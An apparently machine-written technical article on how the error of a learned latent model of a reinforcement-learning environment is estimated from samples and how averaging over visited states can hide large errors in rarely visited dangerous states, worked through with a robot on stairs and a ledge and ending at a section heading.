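# Estimating the error of a learned abstraction from samples, and the states over which that error is averaged

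## What is the error of a learned abstraction, and over which states is it measured?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes a new situation and a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Agents built on neural networks come with few guarantees. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, point out that the convergence results for classical reinforcement learning no longer hold when neural networks are used. People would therefore like to apply formal verification to these agents. Its standard tool, a model checker, takes an explicit mathematical model of a system and a precisely stated property, and computes the probability that the system satisfies the property. But this kind of model checker needs a finite model with known probabilities,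 and a robot's surroundings don't come with one.

One way around this is to learn a small finite model of the environment from the agent's own experience, run the model checker on that model, and apply the result to the real system. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), most of the methods it covers reason over some kind of abstraction. The result applies to the real system only to the extent that the abstraction is accurate. If the model gives a collision in a corridor zero probability when the real probability is one in ten, the model checker's result is correct for the model but wrong for the real corridor. The user therefore needs to measure the model's error, and the measurement depends heavily on which states it includes and how it weights them.

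### Environments, policies and properties

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a starting state or a distribution over starting states. For a robot in a building, the state might be its position, heading and battery charge. The action "forward" might move it half a metre with probability 0.95 and leave it spinning its wheels with probability 0.05. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

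A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, such as a 0.9 probability of turning left at a certain corner. Once the policy is fixed, the agent and its environment form a random process that needs no further input, so every question about the agent's behaviour is a question about probabilities in that process.

Rewards are usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 times its original amount. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

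A safety property says that something bad never happens, such as "the robot never falls". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual technical criterion, which is that every violation shows up within a finite stretch of behaviour. A fall at step 40 violates the property whatever happens afterwards. "The robot eventually reaches its charger" is not a safety property, because no finite run rules out a later arrival. A reach-avoid property requires the agent to reach some target states and never enter any bad ones, as when a robot has to leave a room by the east door without hitting an obstacle.

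Discounting applies to these properties too. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) score a successful run that reaches its target at step $i$ as $\gamma^i$, whereas an ordinary probability would count it as 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a discounted value of 0.9 can therefore mean a 0.9 probability of immediate success, or certain success after about ten steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the ordinary probability of success.

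A shield can also enforce a safety property while the agent runs. It blocks or replaces a policy's actions when their estimated chance of violating a safety specification is too high, and the policy and shield together are called a shielded policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that most existing shields require the designer to already know the transition probabilities relevant to safety.

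### The latent model

A latent model is a second, much smaller MDP that abstracts the real one. An embedding function $\phi$ maps each real state $s$ to a latent state $\phi(s)$. For example, it might map every position within one square metre of corridor, at any battery level above half, to the single latent state "square 14, charged". The latent model has its own transition function $\bar P$ and reward function $\bar R$ and, in the cases that matter for model checking, finitely many states.

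A latent policy $\bar\pi$ chooses actions from the latent state alone, so it can run in both the real building and the latent model. In the building, the robot observes its state $s$, computes $\phi(s)$, draws an action from $\bar\pi(\cdot \mid \phi(s))$ and carries it out, and physics determines the next state. In the latent model, the policy draws an action in the same way, but the next latent state comes from $\bar P$. (Where the real actions are continuous, such as motor torques, a second embedding translates latent actions into real ones.) Since the same policy runs in both, any difference in the robot's chance of falling comes from the model.

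The 2021 method of Delgrange and colleagues learns such a model from a finished policy. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to produce the latent states, the latent transition probabilities and a simplified copy of the policy. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) includes the model's error directly in the training objective, whereas the earlier method minimised a proxy for it. The 2024 work on hierarchical controllers trains the latent policy and the latent model together, without starting from a finished policy.

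All three assume that the embedding preserves the labels that the property mentions, so that a real state is a fall exactly when its latent state is a fall. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by reserving some bits of the latent state for the labels. The model's probability of a fall can still be wrong, even though the labels are always correct.

### The transition loss and the reward loss

To compare the model's predictions with reality one needs a distance between probability distributions. For a finite set of outcomes the usual choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

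$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose a step forward lands the robot on dry floor with probability 0.90 and in a puddle with probability 0.10, but the model assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. Each probability is off by 0.07, and the distance is half the sum of these two differences, or 0.07. The distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. This is the interpretation that matters for safety, because it means that at a distance of 0.07, the model's one-step probability of a fall, or of any other event, is off by at most 0.07.

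The real environment produces real states and the latent model produces latent ones, so the comparison takes an extra step. Take a real state $s$ and an action $a$. The environment gives a distribution over real next states, and passing each of those through $\phi$ turns it into a distribution over latent states, written $\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. The model supplies its own prediction, $\bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)$. The distance between these two is the model's transition error at that one state and action. The transition loss is the average of this error, and the reward loss is the corresponding average for rewards, over some distribution $\xi$ of states and actions:

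$$L_P^{\xi} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\xi}\; TV\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\; \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big)$$

$$L_R^{\xi} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\xi}\; \big|R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|$$

Both expressions contain the unknown environment, so in practice their values have to come from samples.

The comparison happens in the latent space, so discarding detail that makes no difference adds no error, but merging states that behave differently does. Suppose two spots on the floor share one latent state, the robot visits them equally often, and it slips with probability 0 on one and 0.2 on the other. The model has a single slip probability for both, and any value between 0 and 0.2 gives an average error of 0.1. Only a finer embedding can reduce this error.

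For a pure safety or reach-avoid property the reward loss drops out, since the chance of a fall depends only on transitions. Much of the literature also writes the transition loss with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. On a finite latent space where all different states are one unit apart, this equals the total variation distance, as Delgrange and colleagues note. That convention is somewhat crude, because it treats mistaking one patch of corridor for the next as being as large an error as mistaking it for the stairwell.

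### Local and global losses

The formulas leave $\xi$ open, and the choice of $\xi$ does most of the work. The distinction that organises the subject comes from Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, a paper on learning compact latent models with neural networks. Their global losses involve no averaging. They take the largest error over every state and every action:

$$L_P^{\infty} = \sup_{s,a}\; TV\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\; \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big)$$

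and likewise for rewards. (The original has the Wasserstein distance in place of $TV$.) Their local losses are the averages above, taken under a stated $\xi$, typically the states and actions that one policy visits. Suppose a model is off by 0.3 in a storeroom that accounts for a tenth of the robot's steps, and by 0.01 everywhere else. The local transition loss is 0.039 and the global one is 0.3. If the robot stopped going to the storeroom, the local loss would fall to 0.01 and the global loss would stay where it was.

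Gelada and colleagues moved to local losses for practical reasons. In large tasks there is often no data from many regions of the state space, so nobody can measure or minimise the global loss. They mention *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where exploration is notoriously hard. A network of limited size may also do better if it uses its capacity on the states that the agent meets. And an average over samples is the form of objective that gradient descent can handle. The drawback, which they note in a footnote, is that the model's value estimates may be inaccurate in states that the policy rarely visits.

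A local loss therefore means little unless we know which policy's state visits it averages over. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) makes this point about stored training data. We can be sure of a learned model's accuracy only on average over the data that trained it, and that data depends on the policy that collected it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), a survey of open questions, describes current estimators of abstraction error as conservative and often static, in that they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space.

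### The stationary distribution

For verification the usual choice of $\xi$ is the stationary distribution of the latent policy, running in the real environment. It is the long-run share of time that the policy spends in each state. Formally it is a distribution that one more step of the process leaves unchanged:

$$\xi_\pi(s') = \sum_{s,a} \xi_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The share of visits to a state-action pair is $\xi_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. "Visitation distribution" is a broader term for the share of visits over any stated horizon or discount, and the stationary distribution is its long-run case.

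Most reinforcement learning tasks are episodic. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treats training on such a task as an endless series of episodes with a reset after each one. He shows that each policy then has exactly one stationary distribution, which he reports researchers had widely assumed to be non-existent or trivial. The result requires that every episode restart in the same way, whatever happened in the last one, and that the average episode length be finite under every policy. Under these conditions, any state the policy can reach is reachable from any other within two episodes, and the expected time to return to it is finite, so a standard theorem on Markov chains applies. A time limit on episodes is enough to meet the second condition. Balancing a pole with no time limit fails it, because a good enough policy keeps the pole up forever.

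By the same analysis, a state's stationary share equals the expected number of visits per episode divided by the average episode length. If a policy passes through a doorway twice per episode on average, and episodes last 50 steps on average, the doorway accounts for 4% of steps. The reset happens once per episode, so its share, the reset frequency, is one divided by the average episode length. Delgrange and colleagues assume this episodic structure in their 2024 framework, with a reset state that every policy is certain to reach and from which the environment draws a new initial state.

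Even when a stationary distribution exists, a run may settle into it slowly or never. Huang measured this on simulated walking robots. Hopper's state distribution settled after about two average episode lengths and Humanoid's after about 24, while HalfCheetah's cycled around the stationary distribution indefinitely. Adding a random number of idle steps at the start of each episode brought both Humanoid and HalfCheetah to the stationary distribution within about three average episode lengths.

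### The stairs and the ledge

As a running example, suppose a robot starts every episode at a junction, and the safety property is that it never falls. Each step has a 1% chance of a reset, regardless of what has happened so far, including any fall, so episodes average 100 steps and the reset frequency is 0.01.

From the junction, the robot can take the stairs or a narrow ledge. The latent policy takes the stairs in 999 of 1,000 episodes and the ledge in the other. The robot falls on the stairs with probability 0.02, and the latent model assigns the same probability. Crossing the ledge takes a single step, and the robot falls with probability 0.5, but the latent model assigns this a probability of 0. The latent model matches every other transition in the building exactly.

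Delgrange gives a similar example, in which a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor identifies a rarely visited shortcut as a high-reward choice. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and that traffic never appeared in the training data.

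## What does a small average error guarantee about safety?

A model checker run on the robot's latent model gives a fall probability of 0.01998 per episode, all of it from the stairs (0.999 × 0.02). The real probability is 0.02048, because the ledge adds another 0.001 × 0.5. In practice, nobody knows the real probability. At best, a developer knows something about the transition loss $L$ and would like to use it to calculate an upper bound on the gap between the two probabilities. Several formulas do this, and the bounds they give for this example differ by a factor of a hundred.

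### How one-step errors add up

We first need to express safety as a value that we can compute in both the real environment and the model. Delgrange and colleagues point out that safety reduces to reachability, where the goal is to make the value of reaching a bad state small. Let $V(s)$ be the discounted probability that the robot falls when it starts from real state $s$, with a fall after $i$ steps weighted by $\gamma^i$. Let $\bar V(\phi(s))$ be the same quantity in the latent model, and let $e(s,a)$ be the model's transition error at one state and action, so that $L$ is the average of $e$.

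Suppose the robot is in state $s$ and hasn't fallen yet. After one more step, the two values can differ for two reasons. The real next state $s'$ may have a value gap of its own. Or the model may have put some probability on the wrong latent states, and this costs at most $e(s,a)$: the latent value always lies between 0 and 1, so moving a fraction $e$ of the probability from one outcome to another changes the average by at most $e$. Both contributions arrive one step later, which multiplies them by $\gamma$:

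$$|V(s)-\bar V(\phi(s))| \;\le\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,e(s,a) + |V(s')-\bar V(\phi(s'))|\,\big]$$

If the robot has already fallen, the gap is zero, because the embedding preserves labels and both values are 1. Applying the inequality again at $s'$, then at the state after that, and so on, gives

$$|V(s_0)-\bar V(\phi(s_0))| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t+1}\,e(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

So the value gap is at most the expected discounted sum of the one-step errors, which add up rather than multiply. The expectation runs over the states that the robot visits in the real building, so errors in places that only the model's trajectories reach don't enter the sum.

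### Two bounds on the discounted value

If the starting state comes from the stationary distribution, so does the state at every later step, since one more step leaves that distribution unchanged. Every term in the sum then has the same average error $L$, and the total is $\gamma L + \gamma^2 L + \dots$, or

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\xi_{\bar\pi}}\,|V(s)-\bar V(\phi(s))| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$$

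Delgrange and colleagues published this bound in 2021 for discounted reachability, including reachability that must avoid bad states on the way. For a robot observed at a random moment in a very long run, the bound limits the average difference between the true chance of a fall from then on and the chance according to the model. It doesn't limit the difference at any particular moment, such as the start of an episode, which is the moment most users care about.

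To get there, Delgrange and colleagues use the reset state in their 2024 framework. The average above includes the gap at the reset state, weighted by the reset frequency $\xi_{\bar\pi}(s_{reset})$. None of the other terms is negative, so the gap at the reset state is at most the whole average divided by the reset frequency. (The same division works for any other state, with a bound that grows as the state becomes rarer.) The step from the reset state to the first state of the episode takes a factor of $\gamma$ back out, which leaves

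$$|V_I-\bar V_I| \;\le\; \frac{L}{\xi_{\bar\pi}(s_{reset})\,(1-\gamma)}$$

where $V_I$ and $\bar V_I$ are the values at the start of an episode, averaged over starting states. This is a statement about the single number that a model checker would report. Like the average bound, it covers only the policy whose stationary distribution went into $L$.

The reward loss appears in neither formula. It does appear in the corresponding bound on the discounted return, which Delgrange and colleagues give as

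$$\frac{L_R + \gamma K_V L}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $L_R$ is the reward loss and $K_V$ limits how much the model's value can differ between latent states. A return adds up the rewards at every step, so a wrong reward changes it directly, even if the model has every transition right. The bound for a fall probability has no $L_R$ term, because the only reward is a 1 for a fall and the model is given exact labels for the fall states. It has no factor of $K_V$ either, because a probability can't vary by more than 1, whereas a return can vary by an amount of order $1/(1-\gamma)$.

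Both reachability bounds limit a discounted probability, which is awkward for safety work because later failures count less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall that is certain to happen at step 70 has a discounted probability of only about 0.5. Raising $\gamma$ reduces this distortion but loosens the bounds. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the initial-state bound ten times larger, and that bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

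### A bound without discounting

Many safety properties don't need the discount. Whether the robot falls during an episode is settled by the time the episode ends, so a standard simulation argument can bound the difference between the undiscounted probabilities of a fall in the real building and in the latent model. We run the two side by side, using the same random numbers as far as possible, which probabilists call a coupling, and bound the probability that they diverge.

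Both processes start at a reset. As long as the real state's embedding equals the model's latent state, the latent policy receives the same input in both, so we can let both take the same action $a$. Two distributions at total variation distance $d$ can be sampled jointly so that their outcomes agree with probability $1-d$, so we can draw next latent states that agree with probability $1 - e(s,a)$. We then pick a real next state whose embedding is the latent state drawn for the building. If the two latent states disagree, we let the processes run separately from then on.

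The comparison is meaningful only if this construction leaves each process with its own correct probabilities. This is immediate for the building, but the model needs a check, because the chance of agreement depends on the real state $s$, and several real states share one latent state. Whatever $s$ is, the model's next latent state has the distribution $\bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)$, which depends only on the latent state and the action. So the model's run, on its own, is an ordinary run of the latent MDP.

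Now suppose the two processes stay together for the whole episode. They pass through the same latent states, and since labels are preserved, either both contain a fall or neither does. (The latent state must also show when an episode has ended, so that both episodes end together.) The fall probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the probability that the processes come apart before the episode is over. The chance of coming apart at a given step is at most the expected error at that step, and the chance of coming apart at any step is at most the sum:

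$$|p-\bar p| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} e(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $p$ and $\bar p$ are the real and model probabilities of a fall within the episode, and $\tau$ is the number of steps until the next reset. The sum begins with the reset step, so it includes any error in the model's distribution over starting states.

What remains is to connect this sum to $L$. By Huang's result, a state's stationary share is its expected number of visits per episode times the reset frequency. $L$ is therefore the expected error per episode times the reset frequency, and

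$$|p-\bar p| \;\le\; \frac{L}{\xi_{\bar\pi}(s_{reset})}$$

This is the initial-state bound without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The argument also works for the discounted value of a property decided within the episode, because that value lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the labels seen during the episode. For such properties, the coupling bound is always tighter, because the discounted bound accounts for the horizon twice. The average bound already includes the errors expected over roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and dividing by the reset frequency then allows for the entire average gap coming from the reset state. The coupling argument starts at the reset and counts only the errors of one episode.

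The coupling also fixes a small problem in the proof of the initial-state bound. Delgrange and colleagues recommend objectives that count a reset as a failure, because in practice agents train to reach the goal before the episode ends. Under such an objective, the reset state has value zero in both the environment and the model, so the step that carries the value gap from the reset state to the start of the episode no longer works as written. The coupling bound still holds, and so does the initial-state bound, because it is larger than the coupling bound.

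Discounting is still useful for objectives that continue across resets, which tend to be trivial without it. In an endless series of episodes, every reachable state keeps recurring, so the robot eventually falls with probability 1 in both the building and the model. For a fixed number of episodes, one can add up the bounds.

### The numbers for the stairs and the ledge

The robot takes 0.00001 of its steps on the ledge, which is the only place where the model is wrong. The error there is 0.5, so the transition loss is 0.000005.

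Dividing by the reset frequency of 0.01 gives a coupling bound of 0.0005, which equals the true gap. They are equal because each episode has at most one step with an error, and that error is entirely about falling and always goes in the same direction. If the model also overestimated the danger of the stairs, at 0.0205 instead of 0.02, the two errors would almost cancel. The true gap would then be close to zero, but the coupling bound would double to about 0.001. Errors unrelated to falls, such as confusing two patches of dry corridor, also add to the bound in full.

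The initial-state bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.05, a hundred times the true gap. The bound is valid but of little use for confirming a fall probability of 2%.

The calculation so far uses the true $L$, which no developer has. A developer sees only one next state for each step the robot takes, not the probabilities of all the possible ones. From such single transitions they can estimate the surrogate transition loss, which is the average of one minus the probability that the model gave to the latent state that came next. It is an upper bound on $L$, because it compares the prediction with one outcome at a time and so counts the environment's own randomness as error, even when the model is exact. In this building, each step has a 1% chance of a reset and the model has this chance right, so the random resets alone make the surrogate at least $1-(0.99^2+0.01^2) = 0.0198$. The table shows the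 bounds for the true loss, for this minimum, and for a measured loss of 0.2, all at $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reset frequency of 0.01.

| Loss used in the formula | Average bound | Initial-state bound | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 (the true loss) | 0.000495 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0198 (the surrogate's floor) | 1.96 | 198 | 1.98 |
| 0.2 | 19.8 | 2,000 | 20 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bounds in the lower two rows rule nothing out. In this example, the average bound is below 1 only if the loss is under about 0.0101, the coupling bound only if it is under 0.01, and the initial-state bound only if it is under 0.0001.

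The coupling bound also fails for many values other than those in the second row. If each step ends the episode with probability $p$, the surrogate is at least $2p(1-p)$. Dividing by the reset frequency $p$ gives at least $2(1-p)$, which is more than 1 whenever $p$ is below one half. Episodes that end at a fixed time limit avoid the problem if the latent state includes a step counter, because the reset is then predictable. Other randomness in the environment still adds to the surrogate.

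### How many steps the estimate takes

A probably approximately correct (PAC) estimate is within a stated error $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. An upper bound on the loss needs protection only against estimates that are too low. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of a sample average, this takes $\log(1/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ steps, or about 15,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. But the average bound multiplies both the loss and any error in its estimate by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

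The published version of the 2024 framework, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, gives the resulting requirement for the average value gap:

$$T \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma^2\log(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For an allowance of 0.05 on the value gap, at $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to 5.9 million steps. A robot that takes ten steps a second would need about a week to get a precise estimate of the surrogate bound, which is at least 1.96 in this building.

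The initial-state bound requires far more steps, because the number depends on the fourth power of the reset frequency. The number also depends on the estimated loss and the estimated reset frequency, so it can't be calculated in advance, and the paper uses it as a stopping rule for a running simulation. With a loss estimate at the surrogate's floor and a reset frequency of 0.01, the same precision takes about 650 billion steps, or some two thousand years for the same robot. The coupling bound requires far fewer steps. If the reset frequency is known, as it is for a simulator with a fixed reset chance, about 6 million steps are enough for an allowance of 0.05.

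A much simpler way to learn the fall probability of one fixed policy is to run it and count the falls. By the same inequality, about 600 episodes give an upper limit on the fall probability within 0.05 at the same confidence. That is 60,000 steps, or less than two hours. Estimating the transition loss is no safer for the robot, because it requires running the same policy in the same building. If the developer wants only the probability of one event under one policy, using a latent model seems hard to justify. The model becomes useful when the developer has other questions, for instance about properties that nobody thought of when the robot ran, or about more combinations of policies than there is time to try one by one.

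### The experiment with rooms

The 2024 framework is designed to combine policies. Delgrange and colleagues consider an agent that must cross a building of many rooms, where the map of the rooms is known but the dynamics inside them aren't. They train short-range policies that leave a room safely by a given exit. A planner then chooses which exit to take in each room.

Their first test environment is a grid world with nine rooms of 20 × 20 cells. Eleven adversaries move between the rooms, some at random, some along the walls, and some chasing the agent when it comes near. The agent loses a life point when it meets an adversary or runs out of time, and power-ups make it briefly invulnerable. It has to reach a distant position before its life points run out. An ordinary deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the long-term reward of each action, learned to hit fewer adversaries but struggled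 to reach the goal, even though it trained with three life points instead of the room policies' one, and with a time limit five times longer than theirs.

The new method trains one latent policy and one latent model for each exit direction, so it needs four policies instead of 36 for nine rooms with four exits each. The planner uses a much smaller model whose states record which room the agent is entering and from where. The probability of leaving a room by a chosen exit is the discounted value computed in that direction's latent model. These values multiply along a route, so leaving one room after three steps and the next after another three gives $\gamma^3 \times \gamma^3 = \gamma^6$, the same as for a single run of six steps. The researchers also trained a separate network to estimate the positions of the agent and adversaries when the agent enters a room, using data collected by running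 the room policies in random order.

The 2025 version adds an environment built on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game *Doom*. The environment has eight rooms and adversaries that attack the agent, and new adversaries appear about every 60 steps. The agent sees the game's image and its own speed, angle and health.

The measured transition losses, with an allowance of 0.01 at $\delta = 0.05$, were high. In the grid world they were 0.50 for the policy that exits to the right, 0.78 for left, 0.50 for up and 0.48 for down. In ViZDoom they were 0.32, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.48. At $\gamma = 0.99$, these losses give average bounds between 32 and 77.

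The team then ran the complete controller in several versions of each environment, with more rooms or more adversaries, without changing the latent models or policies. For each version, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* reports the share of runs that reached the goal, the discounted value that the latent models predicted, and the discounted value observed in the environment.

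| Environment | Observed success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 11 adversaries, 1 life | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 11 adversaries, 3 lives | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 23 adversaries, 3 lives | 0.493 | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 23 adversaries, 5 lives | 0.567 | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 47 adversaries, 7 lives | 0.027 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |
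| ViZDoom, 8 rooms, 8 adversaries | 0.893 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| ViZDoom, 8 rooms, 14 adversaries | 0.780 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| ViZDoom, 8 rooms, 20 adversaries | 0.393 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The success rates are good, at least up to 25 rooms, for a problem that the ordinary network failed to solve. But the latent models predict discounted values, and the success rates are not discounted, so testing the models means comparing the last two columns.

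The predicted and observed values agree well in ViZDoom, where all three differences are within the reported spread of the observed values. They mostly disagree in the grid world. The prediction is too optimistic in all five rows, and is nearly twice the observed value in the first, about 43 times in the second, and about 760 times in the last. The 2024 version still describes the observed grid-world values as close to the predicted ones. The 2025 version calls them consistent because each prediction lies between the observed discounted value and the observed success rate. This is a weak test because discounting can only lower a success rate, and in the second row any prediction from 0.01 to 0.70 would have passed.

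The grid-world models may be wrong mainly about how long success takes. A success rate of 0.70 with a discounted value of 0.01 corresponds to successful runs of roughly 420 steps. If the models had the success rate right, their predicted value of 0.434 would correspond to successful runs of under 50 steps. Such an error in timing might not matter much for safety. But a discounted value depends on both the chance of success and its speed, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two.

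### Good agreement under a loose bound

In ViZDoom, the predictions are accurate even though the formal bound guarantees nothing. This can happen because the derivation of the bound assumes that every one-step error pushes the value in the same direction and matters for the property. Real errors partly cancel, and many concern details that don't affect whether the agent gets through. The measured loss also includes the environment's own randomness, which is substantial in a game where adversaries appear at random. The true loss may therefore be well below 0.32, but we can't tell from these measurements how far below.

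The 2025 paper takes the agreement as support for the theory because ViZDoom has lower measured losses and better predictions. This would be expected if the measured loss tracked the quality of the model, but the comparison covers only two environments, and one of the four losses is practically the same in both (0.481 for the exit downwards). ViZDoom's measured losses could also be lower because its latent transitions are less random, even if the models fit the transitions equally well in both environments.

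The losses measured in training also do not apply directly to the complete controller. Each one averages over the states visited in training, where the agent starts from entry positions chosen uniformly, but the planner may send it into rooms with a different distribution of entry positions. The theorem that covers the complete controller multiplies the average room loss by a further constant. In the 2024 version, when training and use have the same set of possible entrance states, that constant is the largest ratio between an entrance state's probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 2 and 100 states, it would be about $10^{30}$.

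The agreement in ViZDoom is therefore best read as an ordinary empirical test, with no support from the bound. The model passed for one objective and one controller, in three versions of one game. This is evidence in its favor, and a developer would be right to prefer it to a model that hadn't passed such a test. But the test doesn't justify carrying the result over to another case, as a bound is supposed to do. The first two rows of the grid world results have the same rooms, number of adversaries, latent models and room policies. The only listed change is that the agent has three life points instead of one, yet the difference between the predicted and observed values rises from 0.06 to 0.42.

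A test with few runs can also miss rare events that matter for safety. The observed values in these experiments are averages over 30 runs. If someone tested the robot for 30 episodes in the building with the stairs and the ledge, there would be a 97% chance that it never went onto the ledge.

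## Why can a small average hide a large error in dangerous states?

The robot's latent model assigns a fall on the ledge a probability of 0 when the real probability is 0.5, yet its transition loss is only 0.000005. The loss is this small because the robot spends so few steps on the ledge that the error there hardly changes the average. A sample of ordinary length may also contain no steps on the ledge. Collecting more data will eventually add some, but the ledge's weight in the average will stay just as small.

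### Dilution

Take any region $G$ of the state space, and let $p$ be the share of steps that the robot spends there. The transition loss splits into two parts:

$$L = p\,L_G + (1-p)\,L_{rest}$$

where $L_G$ is the average error inside the region and $L_{rest}$ the average error outside it. A total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the region adds at most $p$ to the loss, however wrong the model is there. For the ledge that is 0.00001. Even a model that predicted a safe crossing when every crossing ended in a fall would add no more than this.

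A developer usually has to do the opposite and infer the error in a region from the loss. If they know only $L$ and $p$, the average error in the region could be as high as $L/p$ or 1, whichever is smaller. A model with a loss of 0.01 could therefore be perfect for 99% of the robot's steps and completely wrong for the other 1%. No formula based only on $L$ and $p$ can rule this out, because such a model would have a loss of 0.01.

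Measured losses tend to be much higher than this. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, trained latent models for five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and measured transition losses between 0.2 and 0.6 for most of them. They attribute part of the loss to the abstraction. A small movement may or may not take the system into a new latent state, so the latent model has to treat a predictable movement as random, and the surrogate transition loss counts that randomness as error. A measured loss of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that the model is badly wrong anywhere, but it doesn't rule out a model that is completely wrong a fifth of the time.

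The surrogate has a further weakness with rare outcomes. For each observed transition, it records one minus the probability that the model gave to the latent state that came next. The robot's model assigns probability 1 to crossing the ledge safely, so the surrogate records 0 after a safe crossing and 1 after a fall, or 0.5 on average. A perfect model would assign each outcome a probability of 0.5, and the surrogate would record 0.5 every time. The two models would therefore have the same average surrogate loss, however many times the robot tried to cross.

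On the stairs, the wrong model can even have the lower surrogate loss. If we treat the stairs as a single step, the correct fall probability of 0.02 gives a surrogate loss of 0.0392 (one minus $0.98^2 + 0.02^2$), while a model in which the robot never falls gives 0.02. Both are valid upper bounds on the true loss, but a developer who chose the model with the lower value would choose the one without falls. Delgrange and colleagues use the measured loss to help choose between latent models, but they estimate the transition probabilities by counting transitions, which doesn't reward a model for leaving out rare outcomes.

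### Missing the region altogether

For their experiments, Delgrange and colleagues allowed an error of 0.01 in the estimated losses, with a 0.005 probability of a larger one. By their formula, which covers the transition loss and the reward loss together, this takes 33,424 steps. Each of the robot's steps has a 0.00001 chance of being on the ledge, so the probability that a sample of this size contains no steps there is

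$$(1-0.00001)^{33{,}424} \approx 0.72$$

Nearly three times out of four, the developer would have no data about the ledge. The PAC estimate would still be correct, because it concerns only the average error. The ledge can change that average by at most 0.00001, a thousandth of the allowed error.

Sampling has to run for about 300,000 steps, or eight hours at ten steps a second, to have a 95% chance of including at least one crossing of the ledge. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the probability of a fall there to within 0.1 takes about 150 crossings. At an average of one crossing per 100,000 steps, that is 15 million steps, or 17 days.

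A small sample can also make a model assign a real danger a probability of exactly zero, because counting gives probability 0 to any outcome that doesn't occur in the data. Delgrange and colleagues counted transitions over 200,000 steps of simulation. In that many steps, the robot would on average cross the ledge twice and fall once, but there is a 37% chance that it would never fall. In that case, if it had crossed at least once, the ledge would be perfectly safe in the resulting model.

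These calculations and the proof behind the figure of 33,424 assume that the steps are independent. This assumption doesn't change the result for the ledge. The robot takes at most one step there per episode, and the roughly 334 episodes in the sample are independent of one another, which gives the same 0.72. But suppose that once in 100,000 episodes the robot goes straight into a flooded basement and stays there until the reset. The basement has about the same share of steps as the ledge, yet the chance that 334 episodes miss it is 99.7%. The chance of missing a region depends on how many separate times the robot enters it, which can't be determined from the region's share of steps.

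Reweighting the data can help with dilution during training. Delgrange and colleagues keep past transitions in a replay buffer, a store from which training draws its examples, and for some tasks they draw more often from latent states that rarely occur. They did this to stop the embedding from mapping everything to a handful of latent states, but it should also help a model learn about places the robot rarely visits, although it can't supply transitions that the robot never made.

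They also identify a systematic gap in the training data, which come from the original policy. The latent policy imitates that policy imperfectly, so it may enter states that the original never reached. They propose two remedies. One is to train the original policy from randomly chosen starting states, so that it can cope with more of the environment. The other is to let the latent policy choose some actions during data collection, half at first and fewer later. They used both for two of their five tasks.

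### The rule of three

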